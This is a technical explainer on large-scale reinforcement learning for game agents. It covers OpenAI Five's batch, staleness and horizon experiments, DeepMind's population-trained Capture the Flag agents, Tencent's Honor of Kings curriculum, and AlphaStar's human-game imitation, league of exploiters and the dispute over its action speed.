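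progress per update = maximum progress / (1 + 𝓑/B).

Here B is the batch size and 𝓑 is the noise scale, the batch size at which an update achieves half of the maximum improvement. OpenAI measured a noise scale of at least 10 million for the full game of Dota. If that figure had applied throughout training, the larger batch should have made training six or seven times as fast, but the observed speedup was only 2.5 times.

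The gap probably has at least two causes. The noise scale usually grows by a factor of ten or more during training, because an agent learns the obvious things first. OpenAI's experiment covered only the beginning of training. The team also used the same learning rate for every batch size, although a larger batch usually allows a higher one. Both would make the experiment understate the value of large batches over a full run, and the speedup did increase with skill during the experiment.

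Later work on other tasks fits this view. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) found that the best batch size rises with total compute in two single-player games. With a hundred times more compute, the best batch was about six times as large in one game and about three times as large in the other. For language models, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that larger batches slow learning at first but lead to higher final performance.

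### Fresh data

The remaining early-training tests kept the batch size fixed and made the data worse. The first of these used out-of-date data. If version N of the network played a move and the optimizers are now working on version M, the data have a staleness of M − N. The team increased staleness by making the game machines queue their data before sending them. A staleness of about eight versions slowed learning markedly, though it amounts to only a few minutes in a project that lasted months. In the final system, the team aimed for a staleness between 0 and 1.

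Some of this sensitivity comes from PPO, which uses the old policy both to correct for a different policy having chosen the actions and to limit each update. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) separated these two uses, making the correction with the policy that had actually played and setting the limit around a more recent one. On 16 simple video games, even slightly stale data hurt ordinary PPO, while their version lost little until the data were about eight rounds of training old. They did not test it on Dota. Staleness remains a problem in training language models, where *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) finds that doubling staleness roughly halves the largest learning rate at which training stays stable.

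Waiting for fresh data, however, slowed training overall. In another run, the optimizers used only data from the current version of the agent and used each sample at most once. This agent learned about as much per version as the ordinary one, but it took nearly three times as long to reach a TrueSkill of 150.

The team also tested the effect of having the optimizers reuse data. It kept the number of optimizers fixed and cut the number of machines that played games to a half, a quarter and an eighth. Using each sample two or three times made learning about half as fast. With an eighth of the game-playing machines, the optimizers used each sample 6.3 times on average, and the agent seemed to stop improving below a TrueSkill of 75, well below the hand-written script's rating. Fewer machines also meant fewer different games at any one time, so repetition may not account for the whole effect.

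Saving on game machines, meaning the CPUs that ran the games and the GPUs that chose the actions, therefore makes little sense. They took about 60 percent of OpenAI's spending, so halving them would cut the daily bill by 30 percent, but if training then took twice as long, the total bill would rise by 40 percent. Doubling the game machines brought a small further improvement. The optimizers draw samples at random, so even when they use each sample once on average, they use some twice and others never.

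Berner and colleagues concluded from these results that good data matter even more than the amount of compute. Two of their tests support this. A system with an eighth of all the machines trained about 2.5 times more slowly than the large one, while a system with an eighth of the game-playing machines but all of the optimizers hardly learned to play. OpenAI's count of petaflop/s-days does not capture this difference, because the optimizers do as much work on repeated data as on fresh data. The penalty for reusing data depends on the algorithm, however. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) describes a method for training language-model agents that performed as well with half of each batch drawn from stored data as with entirely fresh data.

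### Longer horizons

In a separate experiment, the team varied how far ahead the agent counted rewards. It defined this horizon as

H = 0.133 seconds / (1 − γ),

where 0.133 seconds is the length of a step and γ is the discount on later rewards. A horizon of 180 seconds corresponds to a γ of about 0.9993, and one of 12 minutes to about 0.9998.

The team took a skilled agent that had trained with a horizon of 180 seconds, continued its training with several different horizons, and played the resulting agents against the original. Agents with longer horizons won more often, up to the longest tested, 6 to 12 minutes, although the gains shrank. PPO could thus learn from consequences thousands of steps away, and lengthening the horizon improved play without a larger system. Rerun overtook OpenAI Five with a horizon of only 6 minutes, so reaching that level did not require the 14 minutes that OpenAI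 Five eventually used.

### Beyond the first week

The tests of batch size, staleness and reuse all stop early in training, at a TrueSkill of 175, far below the 254 of the agent that beat OG. Results from the first week may not hold later. OpenAI's work on hero numbers gives a reason for caution. Early in training, agents with 80 heroes learned only about 20 percent more slowly than agents with 17, and Berner and colleagues suggested that a full run might need about 20 percent more time. Yet OpenAI had already failed to get its trained agent ready to play just 25 heroes against OG.

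Some evidence about longer runs comes from a simpler version of the game. In *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023) trained networks of many sizes on one-against-one Dota, using only fresh data, and only once. Each doubling of compute added about the same number of TrueSkill points, except at the highest ratings, perhaps because the agents were nearing the best that networks of this type could do. With ten times the compute, it was most efficient to make the network about six times as large and train it for only 1.7 times as many steps, though they warn that such figures are uncertain. From a crude comparison, they also think people need 100 to 1,000 times less play to reach the same level than even an extrapolated, infinitely large network.

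## Quake III and Honor of Kings: populations and larger hero pools

OpenAI trained a single Dota agent with a fixed reward function, settings that people adjusted by hand, and a pool of 17 heroes. In the same period, DeepMind trained 30 agents together to play Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena, and used an evolutionary process to adjust their rewards and settings. Tencent trained an agent to play 40 heroes in Honor of Kings, a mobile game similar to Dota. With a staged curriculum, the agent reached professional level in 336 hours. Training on random line-ups, as OpenAI had done, did not produce a professional-level agent for the 40 heroes in 480 hours on the same machines.

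### Capture the Flag

In Capture the Flag, each team tries to carry the other team's flag back to its own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. A player who is tagged by an opponent returns to base and drops the flag if carrying it. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained for games of two against two on randomly generated maps. The agents received the screen image, reduced to 84 by 84 pixels, whereas OpenAI Five received lists of units and positions. Fifteen times a second, each agent chose one of 540 combinations of turning, moving, jumping and tagging.

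An agent that trained by self-play with a reward only for the final result learned nothing. A likely reason is the discount on later rewards. DeepMind set γ to 0.99, so at the start of a 4,500-step game, a reward at the end has a weight of 0.99⁴⁵⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The agents therefore needed rewards for events that came sooner. The game registers 13 kinds of event, such as picking up the flag or being tagged, and each agent had its own value for each kind. These values started at random sizes, and population-based training adjusted them.

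### How population-based training works

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, had introduced the method as a general way to tune settings, such as the learning rate, while networks train. For Capture the Flag, DeepMind repeated four steps:

1. Train. Each of the 30 agents learns by reinforcement learning from its own rewards. For every game, the system picks one agent at random, adds three others that are mostly of similar strength, and splits the four into teams at random.
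2. Compare. From time to time, the system pairs an agent with another from the population and uses their Elo ratings to estimate how often two copies of one would beat two copies of the other.
3. Copy. If the gap is large enough, the weaker agent takes over the better agent's network, reward values and settings. The threshold is a win probability of 70 percent, which corresponds to a difference of about 74 points between the two agents.
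4. Perturb. Most of the copied reward values and settings each have a 5 percent chance of moving up or down by 20 percent. The agent then trains for 1,000 games before it can change them again.

Reinforcement learning makes each agent better at earning its own rewards, while copying spreads the rewards that lead to wins. Early in training, the agents' reward for picking up the enemy flag was high. It later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an enemy capture both doubled.

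The 2017 paper uses a small example to show why it helps to change settings during training. Two workers try to maximize 1.2 − (a² + b²), starting from a = b = 0.9, but one worker's settings let it improve only a, and the other's let it improve only b. With fixed settings, both get stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. A worker that first reduces a and then switches settings to reduce b can approach the maximum of 1.2.

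OpenAI hurriedly changed the learning rate before The International, and Berner and colleagues later wrote that automated systems should make such choices in future. Population-based training automates these choices in about the time of one training run, but it needs enough compute to train every member of the population at once.

### What the population added

In *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind ran 1,920 games at a time and trained the agents for about 450,000 games, or two billion steps, which is a little over four years of play. The agents passed average human players after about 100,000 games and strong ones after about 180,000. If the 450,000 figure is for each agent, the whole population played for about 130 years, compared with 45,000 years for OpenAI Five. The paper doesn't give the number of chips, so the training compute in FLOPs is unknown.

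DeepMind trained agents without some of the components to see what each contributed. In one test, it removed the opponents and counted the flags that two copies of an agent fetched together on unfamiliar maps.

| Training method | Flags per match |
|---|---|
| Self-play, with Quake's standard points as rewards | 9 |
| Population, with the same rewards | 14 |
| Population, with evolved rewards | 23 |
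| Population, with evolved rewards and a two-speed memory | 37 |

The two-speed memory has one LSTM that updates at every step and another that updates every 5 to 20 steps. It accounts for the largest gain in the table, so much of the final agent's skill at this task came from the design of the network. The gain from 9 to 14 flags may have come from any of several effects of population training, which gave the agents more varied partners and opponents, tuned their settings, and trained 30 networks instead of one. In full games with opponents, the self-play agent with standard points stopped improving before it reached the level of strong human players.

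DeepMind then had its agents play with and against 40 people who had experience of first-person games. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans. A human beat two agents only with another agent as a teammate, and then in 5 percent of games. Playing these experienced humans was a less demanding test than playing the professional teams that OpenAI Five faced.

In a separate test for weaknesses, two professional game testers played against a pair of agents on one fixed map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours they could win consistently by mapping the routes the agents preferred and talking to each other to coordinate captures that avoided those routes. When the map changed every game, they won only 25 percent of games, even after twelve hours of practice. The random maps made the agents' habits hard to exploit but did not remove them. Dota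 2 always uses the same map, so a human team with enough time might have found similar habits in OpenAI Five.

The agents also had faster reflexes than people. They tried to tag a newly visible opponent after 258 milliseconds on average, while people took 559, and they succeeded 80 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for people. DeepMind later trained agents with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds. Strong human players won only 21 percent of games against these agents, and the testers won 30 percent, so reflexes explain only part of the agents' advantage. DeepMind went on to use population training in AlphaStar's league.

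### Honor of Kings, one against one

Honor of Kings has the same basic rules as Dota 2, but *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* describes it as simpler, with a smaller map, fewer abilities per hero and usually shorter games. Tencent first worked on the one-against-one version, in which both players use the same hero. In *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained each hero separately on 48 GPUs and 18,000 CPU cores, which produced about 500 years of play a day. In a typical run, the agent beat the game's built-in program after 6 hours, reached the top 1 percent of players after 30 hours and matched professionals after 70 hours, or 140 GPU-days for one hero.

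Five leading professionals each played a best-of-five match against the agents, using a hero they specialized in. The agents won all five matches and lost one game. At a public event in Shanghai, where anyone who beat an agent won a $600 phone, the agents won 2,096 of 2,100 games.

Tencent used PPO with some additions. One, the action mask, is a set of hand-written rules that blocks impossible or pointless actions, such as walking into a wall or using an ability that isn't ready. It cut training time from 80 hours to 65 without changing the agent's final strength. Two other additions, a memory and a mechanism for choosing targets, made the agent stronger. After 80 hours of training, an agent with all three won 90 percent of its games against a version trained for the same time without them.

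Tencent also changed PPO's limit on updates, because its training data came from many different versions of the policy. Suppose an old version chose an action with probability 0.01, the current one chooses it with probability 0.5, and its advantage is −0.38. The ratio ρ is then 50, and PPO's objective for this action is 50 × −0.38 = −19, enough for one bad sample to distort an update. For actions with a negative advantage, Tencent's version uses

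max(min(ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â), cÂ),

with c = 3. The result can't fall below 3 × −0.38 = −1.14, so very old data have less influence.

### Why the number of line-ups explodes

In a five-against-five game, ten different heroes take part. With a pool of 17, there are 19,448 ways to choose the ten and 252 ways to divide them into two teams:

19,448 × 252 = 4,900,896.

With 40 heroes, the count is

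847,660,528 × 252 = 213,610,453,056.

The pool is 2.4 times as large but allows more than 43,000 times as many line-ups. The 2025 review gives 1.56 × 10¹⁶ line-ups for the 113 heroes of a later version of Honor of Kings.

At 45 minutes a game, OpenAI Five's 45,000 years of training come to about 500 million games. That is enough to play every possible line-up from a pool of 17 heroes about a hundred times, but with 40 heroes there would be about 400 line-ups for every game played. An agent with a large pool can't practice each line-up, so it has to apply what it learns about a hero in one line-up to many others. How much extra training a larger pool requires depends on how well the agent does this.

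OpenAI's early-training test with 80 heroes doesn't settle how much more training a larger pool requires, though it suggested the increase is small. Berner and colleagues drew the training teams at random from the whole pool but rated every agent in games with the same five heroes, so they didn't measure how well the agent played the other 75.

OpenAI suggested three reasons for its failure with 25 heroes: the network might be too small, the agent might need better-matched opponents, or new heroes might need more time to catch up with those the agent already played well. The last reason would fit both results, since the 80-hero agent started learning all its heroes at the same time. But Tencent found that random line-ups caused trouble even for an agent that learned every hero from the beginning.

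### Tencent's curriculum

*Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a three-phase curriculum in which each phase ends when the agents' ratings level off.

In the first phase, Tencent divides the 40 heroes into four groups of ten. Each group is split into two fixed teams of five that are about equally strong, according to records of human games. For each of these four line-ups, a separate teacher network learns to play by self-play. This is much easier because the heroes on both sides never change.

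The second phase combines the four teachers into one network, the student, through a process called distillation. The student plays the teachers' line-ups, and in each situation the relevant teacher supplies its own action probabilities and value estimates. Training minimizes the sum, over all teachers *i* and steps *t*, of

H(πᵢ(sₜ), π(sₜ)) + Σₖ (Vᵢᵏ(sₜ) − Vᵏ(sₜ))².

The first term, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's action probabilities π match the teacher's πᵢ. The second term compares their value estimates V, which Tencent splits into five kinds of reward *k*, such as farming, damage and winning. Because the student chooses the moves, it also trains on the teacher's outputs in situations its own mistakes create. The student is slightly weaker than the teachers, but it can play all 40 heroes.

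In the third phase, the student continues with ordinary self-play on random line-ups from the whole pool.

Tencent compared this curriculum with training on random line-ups from the start, using 320 GPUs and 35,000 CPUs for each run. The target was the rating of an agent trained on only ten heroes, which reaches professional level quickly.

| Heroes | Random line-ups | Curriculum | Curriculum phases |
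|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 192 hours | 144 hours | 72 + 48 + 24 |
| 40 | Target not reached after 480 hours | 336 hours | 144 + 48 + 144 |

After 480 hours, the agent trained on random line-ups was still 400 Elo points below the target. On the standard scale, it would win about one game in eleven against an agent at that level. The curriculum saved a quarter of the time with 20 heroes, but with 40, only the agent trained with the curriculum reached the target on this hardware. That agent's network had only 17 million parameters, about a ninth as many as OpenAI Five's, so a pool of 40 does not require a very large network.

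Even with the curriculum, doubling the hero pool multiplied the total training time by 2.3. The first phase took twice as long because there were twice as many teachers, and the final phase took six times as long. These figures come from a different game and a higher level of skill than OpenAI's test, but they suggest that its estimate of 20 percent more time for 80 heroes was optimistic.

The 40-hero run took 4,480 GPU-days, not counting earlier experiments or the system for choosing heroes before a match. Tencent could not evaluate every line-up in advance as OpenAI had, so it trained one network on 30 million self-play samples to predict the winner and a second to guide a search through possible picks. Teams chosen this way won 68 percent of games against teams made up of the heroes with the highest win rates.

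### Results against professionals and the public

Tencent's agent played professional teams every week from February to April 2020 and won 40 of 42 matches. Tencent encouraged the professionals to use their best heroes and try different strategies. They had ten weeks to look for weaknesses, which was longer than OG had against OpenAI Five. An earlier version with 20 heroes had won all 30 of its matches.

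In the first five days of May, Tencent opened the agent to players at about the game's highest rank, who could play it repeatedly and earned rewards for beating it. The agent won 627,280 of 642,047 matches, or 97.7 percent. OpenAI Five had won 99.4 percent of its public games, but its opponents were players of every level. Tencent did not report how the 14,767 losses were distributed among players, so it's unclear whether some had found a reliable way to win.

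The agent's response time was 193 milliseconds, and it performed about 80 actions a minute, as did top players. The human teams could choose only from the agent's 40 heroes, out of the 101 in the game by October 2020.

### Honor of Kings research since then

Tencent wrote in 2020 that it was training an agent for the full set of heroes. It does not appear to have published results for that agent, and the 2025 review still presents the 40-hero agent as the main advance over OpenAI Five.

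Much of the recent research on Honor of Kings uses it to train language models. Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Games*, trained models to make strategic decisions in the game and explain them in words. According to TechNode's *Tencent tests new framework that trains AI models to think strategically* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model chose correctly 90.9 percent of the time after 2,000 training steps, compared with 86.7 percent for the much larger DeepSeek-R1. These figures measure individual decisions based on real match data, not wins against professionals. *What-If Analysis of Large Language Models* describes a model that learns to predict in words how a game will develop after a possible action.

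*MOBA-VL* (2026) returns to playing the game itself, with a model that sees only screenshots. Its training starts from about 1,000 minutes (less than 17 hours) of recorded human play. The researchers used these recordings to train a second model that infers players' actions from video, which let them expand the training data. The system also builds on Qwen3.5, a model that had already gone through its own large training run, so the small amount of recorded play does not mean that it took less computation than Tencent's self-play training.

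## AlphaStar: StarCraft II with human games and a league of agents

AlphaStar's training began with 971,000 recorded games between people. OpenAI Five had started from random play, with hand-chosen rewards for events such as earning gold. DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar mainly for winning and used the human games to steer it toward strategies worth learning. It then trained twelve agents together in a league, nine of them to find weaknesses in the others. In 2019 the final agents ranked above 99.8 percent of the players on StarCraft II's European server, but the best professionals were still stronger.

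### Copying human players

Vinyals and colleagues first trained one network for each of the game's three races to predict human players' actions, using replays from players rated above 3,500. At each step, the network received the situation the player faced and gave a probability to every possible action. Training raised the probability of the action the player chose. The agent played no games of its own at this stage.

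The network has 139 million weights and uses 55 million of them during a match. Its main input is a list of up to 512 units and buildings, with their positions, health and other properties. A transformer, the kind of network used in most language models, compares the items on this list, and an LSTM provides memory. The network then chooses the parts of an action one at a time, so it doesn't have to list all 10^26 combinations. Each choice can depend on the earlier ones.

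After imitation alone, the full design beat Elite, one of the opponents built into the game, in 87 percent of games, while a simpler network won 7 percent. Extra training on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200 raised the win rate from 87 to 96 percent in Protoss-versus-Protoss games.

On Blizzard's server, the three imitation networks had an average rating of 3,699, above 84 percent of players. This is a good amateur level, but far below that of the players whose games the networks were last trained on.

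### Giving the agent a strategy to follow

StarCraft II players win in many different ways, and DeepMind wanted a single network to be able to play all of them. From each replay, the researchers extracted a summary of the player's strategy, called z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, in order, and the units, buildings, effects and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z along with the game situation, so it learned to follow the strategy z described. In 10 percent of cases the researchers left z blank, so the network also learned to play without being given a strategy.

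During reinforcement learning, a main agent still often received the z of a randomly chosen human game and earned extra rewards for following it. One reward depended on the edit distance between the agent's build order and the human's, which is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. If the human built a pylon, a gateway and a second gateway, and the agent built a pylon, a gateway and a forge, the distance is 1. Another reward was based on comparing the lists of units and buildings item by item. Each kind of reward was active only a quarter of the time.

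This is a form of reward shaping, but the targets come from human games rather than from a designer's estimate of how much a kill or gold is worth. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that choosing what to include in z required knowledge of StarCraft. The final agents received no z when they played people online, and they chose their own strategies.

### Learning from wins

Apart from the rewards for following z, an agent got +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. DeepMind didn't discount later rewards, so a win counted fully however long it took. As with OpenAI Five, one set of machines played games while another updated the network, so the updates used data from slightly older policies. DeepMind combined three methods to learn from this data.

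The first, TD(λ), trains the value estimate V. It moves V(sₜ) toward

V(sₜ) + δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …,

where δ is again the surprise at each step. OpenAI Five used the same kind of weighted sum to give credit to actions. Here it corrects the value estimate itself.

V-trace reduces the influence of actions that the current policy would be less likely to take. It multiplies each policy update by

ρₜ = min(π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ), 1).

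Suppose an older version of the agent attacked with probability 0.2 and the current version would attack with probability 0.05. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is 0.25, so the sample gets a quarter of full weight. If the current probability were 0.4, the ratio would be 2, and V-trace would cap it at 1.

When V-trace uses the results of later steps, it multiplies the ratios of those steps together. Five steps with a ratio of 0.5 each leave only 3 percent of the original weight. In StarCraft II this can discard useful data, because orders that send a unit to neighboring points count as different actions even when they have the same effect. DeepMind therefore applied the correction separately to different parts of an action and did not use it in TD(λ).

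The third method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), was new. It gives an action credit for the good play that followed it, but stops counting at the first later action that turned out worse than expected. The return it uses is

Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁ if the next action turned out at least as well as V predicted,

Gₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) otherwise.

Suppose an agent launches an attack when V is 0, and V then climbs to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.4. The agent then blunders, V drops to −0.2, and the agent loses the game. The final result would give the attack a score of −1. UPGO stops just before the blunder and gives the attack 0.4, so the agent can learn from a good attack in a lost game.

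Vinyals and colleagues tested these methods by training agents against a fixed group of ten opponents, which avoided the complication of changing opponents. With V-trace alone, the agent won 49 percent of its games on average. Using TD(λ) for the value estimate raised this to 73 percent, and adding UPGO raised it to 82 percent. During training, the value estimate also used the opponent's observations, which made its predictions much more reliable. Without them, the win rate fell from 82 to 22 percent. The policy never received these observations, so the agent did not need them in a real match.

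### Staying close to human play

These methods improve strategies the agent already tries, but they are poor at finding new ones. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it switches to aircraft, it uses them badly at first and loses more often, so training moves it back to ground units. To discover that aircraft can win, it would have to find a sequence of thousands of suitable actions by chance.

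DeepMind therefore penalized agents throughout training for moving away from the imitation network. The penalty was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the agent's action probabilities and the imitation network's, which is zero when they match and grows as they move apart. An agent could still depart from human habits if doing so won enough games, but the penalty kept it from forgetting a strategy it had not yet learned to use well.

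Vinyals and colleagues measured the value of human games in a series of small experiments. These used only Protoss-against-Protoss games on one map, with only main agents in the league. Training stopped after 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of what each agent processed in the full run. The ratings below are on DeepMind's internal scale, on which a program that never acts scores 0, the game's Very Easy opponent 418 and its Elite opponent 603.

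| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation network | 1,020 |
| The same, with the KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with z as well | 1,540 |

The agent that learned without human games was weaker than the Very Easy opponent. Reinforcement learning added only 84 points to imitation when nothing kept the agent near human play, and the KL penalty, which did keep it there, added another 380. Human games therefore helped throughout reinforcement learning as well as at the start.

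The experiment leaves open whether StarCraft II can be learned from scratch. David Silver, one of the project's leaders, said in January 2019 that an early version trained only by self-play had beaten the built-in opponents with basic strategies. A longer run or shaped rewards like OpenAI Five's might have produced a stronger agent. But with a reward for winning and this much computation, the agent hardly played without human games and played well with them.

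### Three kinds of agents

The KL penalty preserves strategies that people already use, but it doesn't stop an agent from cycling among them. According to DeepMind, even fictitious self-play, in which an agent trains against all its past versions, failed to produce strong StarCraft II players. DeepMind compares its solution to practicing with friends, who can help by repeatedly attacking the player's weak points even if they can't beat everyone.

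The league trained twelve agents at a time, all of which started from the imitation networks. The system periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player for others to play against. By the end, it had created almost 900 players.

- **Main agents**, one for each race, had to beat everyone. They played 35 percent of their games against the current main agents and 50 percent against all saved players. The other 15 percent went to old main agents they could no longer beat and to saved main exploiters. The system saved a copy every 2 billion steps and never reset them.
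- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. They also practiced against older, easier versions, especially while they won fewer than 20 percent of their games against the current ones. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 percent of games, or after 4 billion steps, the system saved it and reset it to the imitation network.
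- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that no saved player could beat. The system saved them when they beat every player in more than 70 percent of games, or after 2 billion steps, and then reset them a quarter of the time.

Without resets, a main exploiter that has found a successful early attack would keep refining it while the main agents learn to defend against it. Restarting the exploiter from human play gives it a chance to find a different weakness.

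An exploiter can be a poor player in other respects. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles among the saved players that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 made up entirely of main agents. Main exploiters became less successful as training went on, which suggests that the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

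With hundreds of saved players, an agent that picks opponents at random spends most of its time on players it already beats. DeepMind's alternative, prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), picks opponent B for agent A with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum covers every possible opponent C. The usual weighting is f(x) = (1 − x)^p. A larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents.

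Suppose an agent has three possible opponents and beats them in 95, 60 and 20 percent of games. With p = 2, their weights are 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.4² = 0.16 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.8025. The hardest opponent therefore gets 0.64 / 0.8025, or about 80 percent of the games. The table compares this with other choices.

| Agent's win rate | Random choice | (1 − x) | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
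| 95% | 33% | 4% | 0.3% | 11% |
| 60% | 33% | 32% | 20% | 54% |
| 20% | 33% | 64% | 80% | 36% |

The last column is a weighting that favors opponents of similar strength. DeepMind used it for main exploiters and struggling main agents, because an agent that loses nearly every game learns little.

The weighting matters most when a single exploiter finds a serious weakness. Suppose a main agent wins 95 percent of its games against each of 899 players but always loses to the 900th. If it chose opponents at random, it would meet that player once in 900 games and could keep a high average win rate without fixing the weakness. With PFSP and p = 2, it would meet that player in about 31 percent of games.

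### What the league added

In the same small experiments, Vinyals and colleagues compared several ways of choosing opponents. They measured forgetting by each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions.

| Training opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | about 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP only | 1,273 | about 70% |
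| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | about 70% |

Plain self-play was only 21 points weaker than the mixture, a difference that hardly affects who wins. But it forgot more and lost more than half its games against the past opponent it did worst against. Fictitious self-play, the method with the best theoretical guarantee, produced the weakest agent within this budget. It avoided forgetting, but learned too slowly because it played so many games against opponents it had already beaten.

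Exploiters made a larger difference to strength. Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. DeepMind also compared whole leagues using the best mixture of agents from each, which penalizes leagues with exploitable strategies. Scores rose from 6 percent with main agents only to 35 percent with main exploiters added and 62 percent with both kinds of exploiter.

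If each agent in these leagues trained for 10 billion steps, as seems likely, the leagues with exploiters also used more computation in total. The experiment shows that adding exploiters is a good use of extra machines, but not that it is better than using the same machines for a larger or longer run of the main agents. All the agents compared played Protoss on a single map, so the gains may be larger or smaller in the full league.

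### The size of the run

Each of the twelve agents trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days, so the league used 384 TPUs and 16,896 TPU-days. Half of the TPUs computed moves in the training games, and the other half updated the networks. The league ran 192,000 matches at once on the equivalent of about 50,000 CPU cores. These figures leave out the earlier experiments.

For each agent, the TPUs that updated its network processed about 50,000 steps a second, which comes to

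50,000 × 86,400 × 44 ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 steps.

Training used each piece of data twice, so about half of these steps were new experience. At an average of 0.37 seconds a step, that is roughly 1,100 years of StarCraft II per agent, or 13,000 years for the league. OpenAI Five played about 45,000 years of Dota 2. The league trained three main agents, one for each race, and nine exploiters, so only a quarter of AlphaStar's computation went directly into the agents that later played people.

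### The January 2019 dispute

An earlier version of AlphaStar had already beaten two professionals, but under conditions that many players considered unfair. DeepMind announced on January 24, 2019 that AlphaStar had won 5–0 against Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional Zerg player who played Protoss in these games, and then 5–0 against Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. This version came from a 14-day league that used 16 TPUs per agent, and it could play only Protoss against Protoss, on one map. DeepMind entered a different agent in each game, so neither player could use what he had learned about one agent in later games.

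Irpan (2019) thought some of the criticism was fair, and described its two main points. One was that AlphaStar received details of everything its units could see, while a person sees only a small part of the map in detail and has to move the camera to look elsewhere. In one game, MaNa sent in Dark Templars, which are invisible without special detectors. The instant they came into range, AlphaStar began to build Observers, which can detect them. Irpan didn't think a person could react that quickly.

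The other complaint was about speed, which players measure in actions per minute (APM). DeepMind reported that AlphaStar averaged about 280 APM, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind had also limited the agents to 600 APM over any five seconds and to lower averages over longer periods. But 600 APM over five seconds allows 50 actions, and an agent could use most of them in a single second of battle. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note to its article explaining that TLO's figure was high because he used rapid-fire keys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of either player.

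In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) checked what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions per minute over five seconds, and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building, which had little effect. AlphaStar reached its peak while giving precise orders to individual units in the battle that probably decided the game.

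Korzekwa then compared battles in AlphaStar's games against MaNa with those in 15 games between professionals. The professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and he found no clear case above 450. AlphaStar exceeded 400 in combat 14 times, and its peak was close to 500 or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa sorted actions into combat and non-combat by eye and called the sorting uncertain, but he concluded that AlphaStar probably won through speed.

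DeepMind disagreed, attributing the wins to better decisions rather than clicking speed, reaction time or the unrestricted view. AlphaStar shifted its attention between parts of the map about 30 times a minute, about as often as the professionals did. DeepMind had also trained a new agent that had to move a camera. After seven days, its estimated rating on an internal leaderboard was above 7,000, almost as high as an agent with the full view.

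MaNa beat this camera agent in a live game on the day of the announcement. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019), a report on the StarCraft site TL.net, attributes the win to careful scouting and an army of Immortals, which overpowered the agent's large force of Stalkers. Korzekwa adds that MaNa found a way to exploit the agent's poor handling of its units. He suspects that the camera and the shorter training explain most of the loss, but can't rule out that the earlier agents had similar flaws and that MaNa needed a few games to find them.

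One game is not enough to decide between these explanations, but it weakens DeepMind's argument about the camera. The agents on the internal leaderboard had learned from one another, and the new agent's rating there did not reveal a weakness that a person found in his first game against it.

### Playing under stricter limits

DeepMind changed the interface before it tested AlphaStar on Blizzard's public server in the summer of 2019. The agent now had to move a camera and received only limited information about enemy units outside its view. It could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, including camera movements. It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing the game and acting, on top of the time it chose to wait between observations.

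Under these limits, AlphaStar was slower than its human opponents by the game's own count. As Protoss, it averaged 205 APM, while people averaged 234. In the fastest 0.1 percent of moments, AlphaStar reached 537 APM and people reached 907. These figures alone are not enough to answer Korzekwa's objection, because people waste many of their fastest actions. However, in replays from the public server, he found peaks of only about 380 APM, and these occurred outside combat.

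TLO, who helped DeepMind set the limits, said that AlphaStar's control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. He was also a co-author of the paper, so his opinion was not independent. AlphaStar still differed from human players in that it could select any group of its units anywhere on the map, and its input included details that people have to remember or infer, such as an enemy unit's armor upgrades. But it could target points within its camera view less precisely than a person with a mouse.

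In tests against the built-in Elite opponent, the camera lowered the win rate of imitation networks from 96 to 87 percent. In DeepMind's small experiments, agents with a much stricter limit on actions became weaker, but surprisingly, so did agents with a looser limit or none. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents that could act faster spent their training perfecting their control of units instead of learning a variety of strategies.

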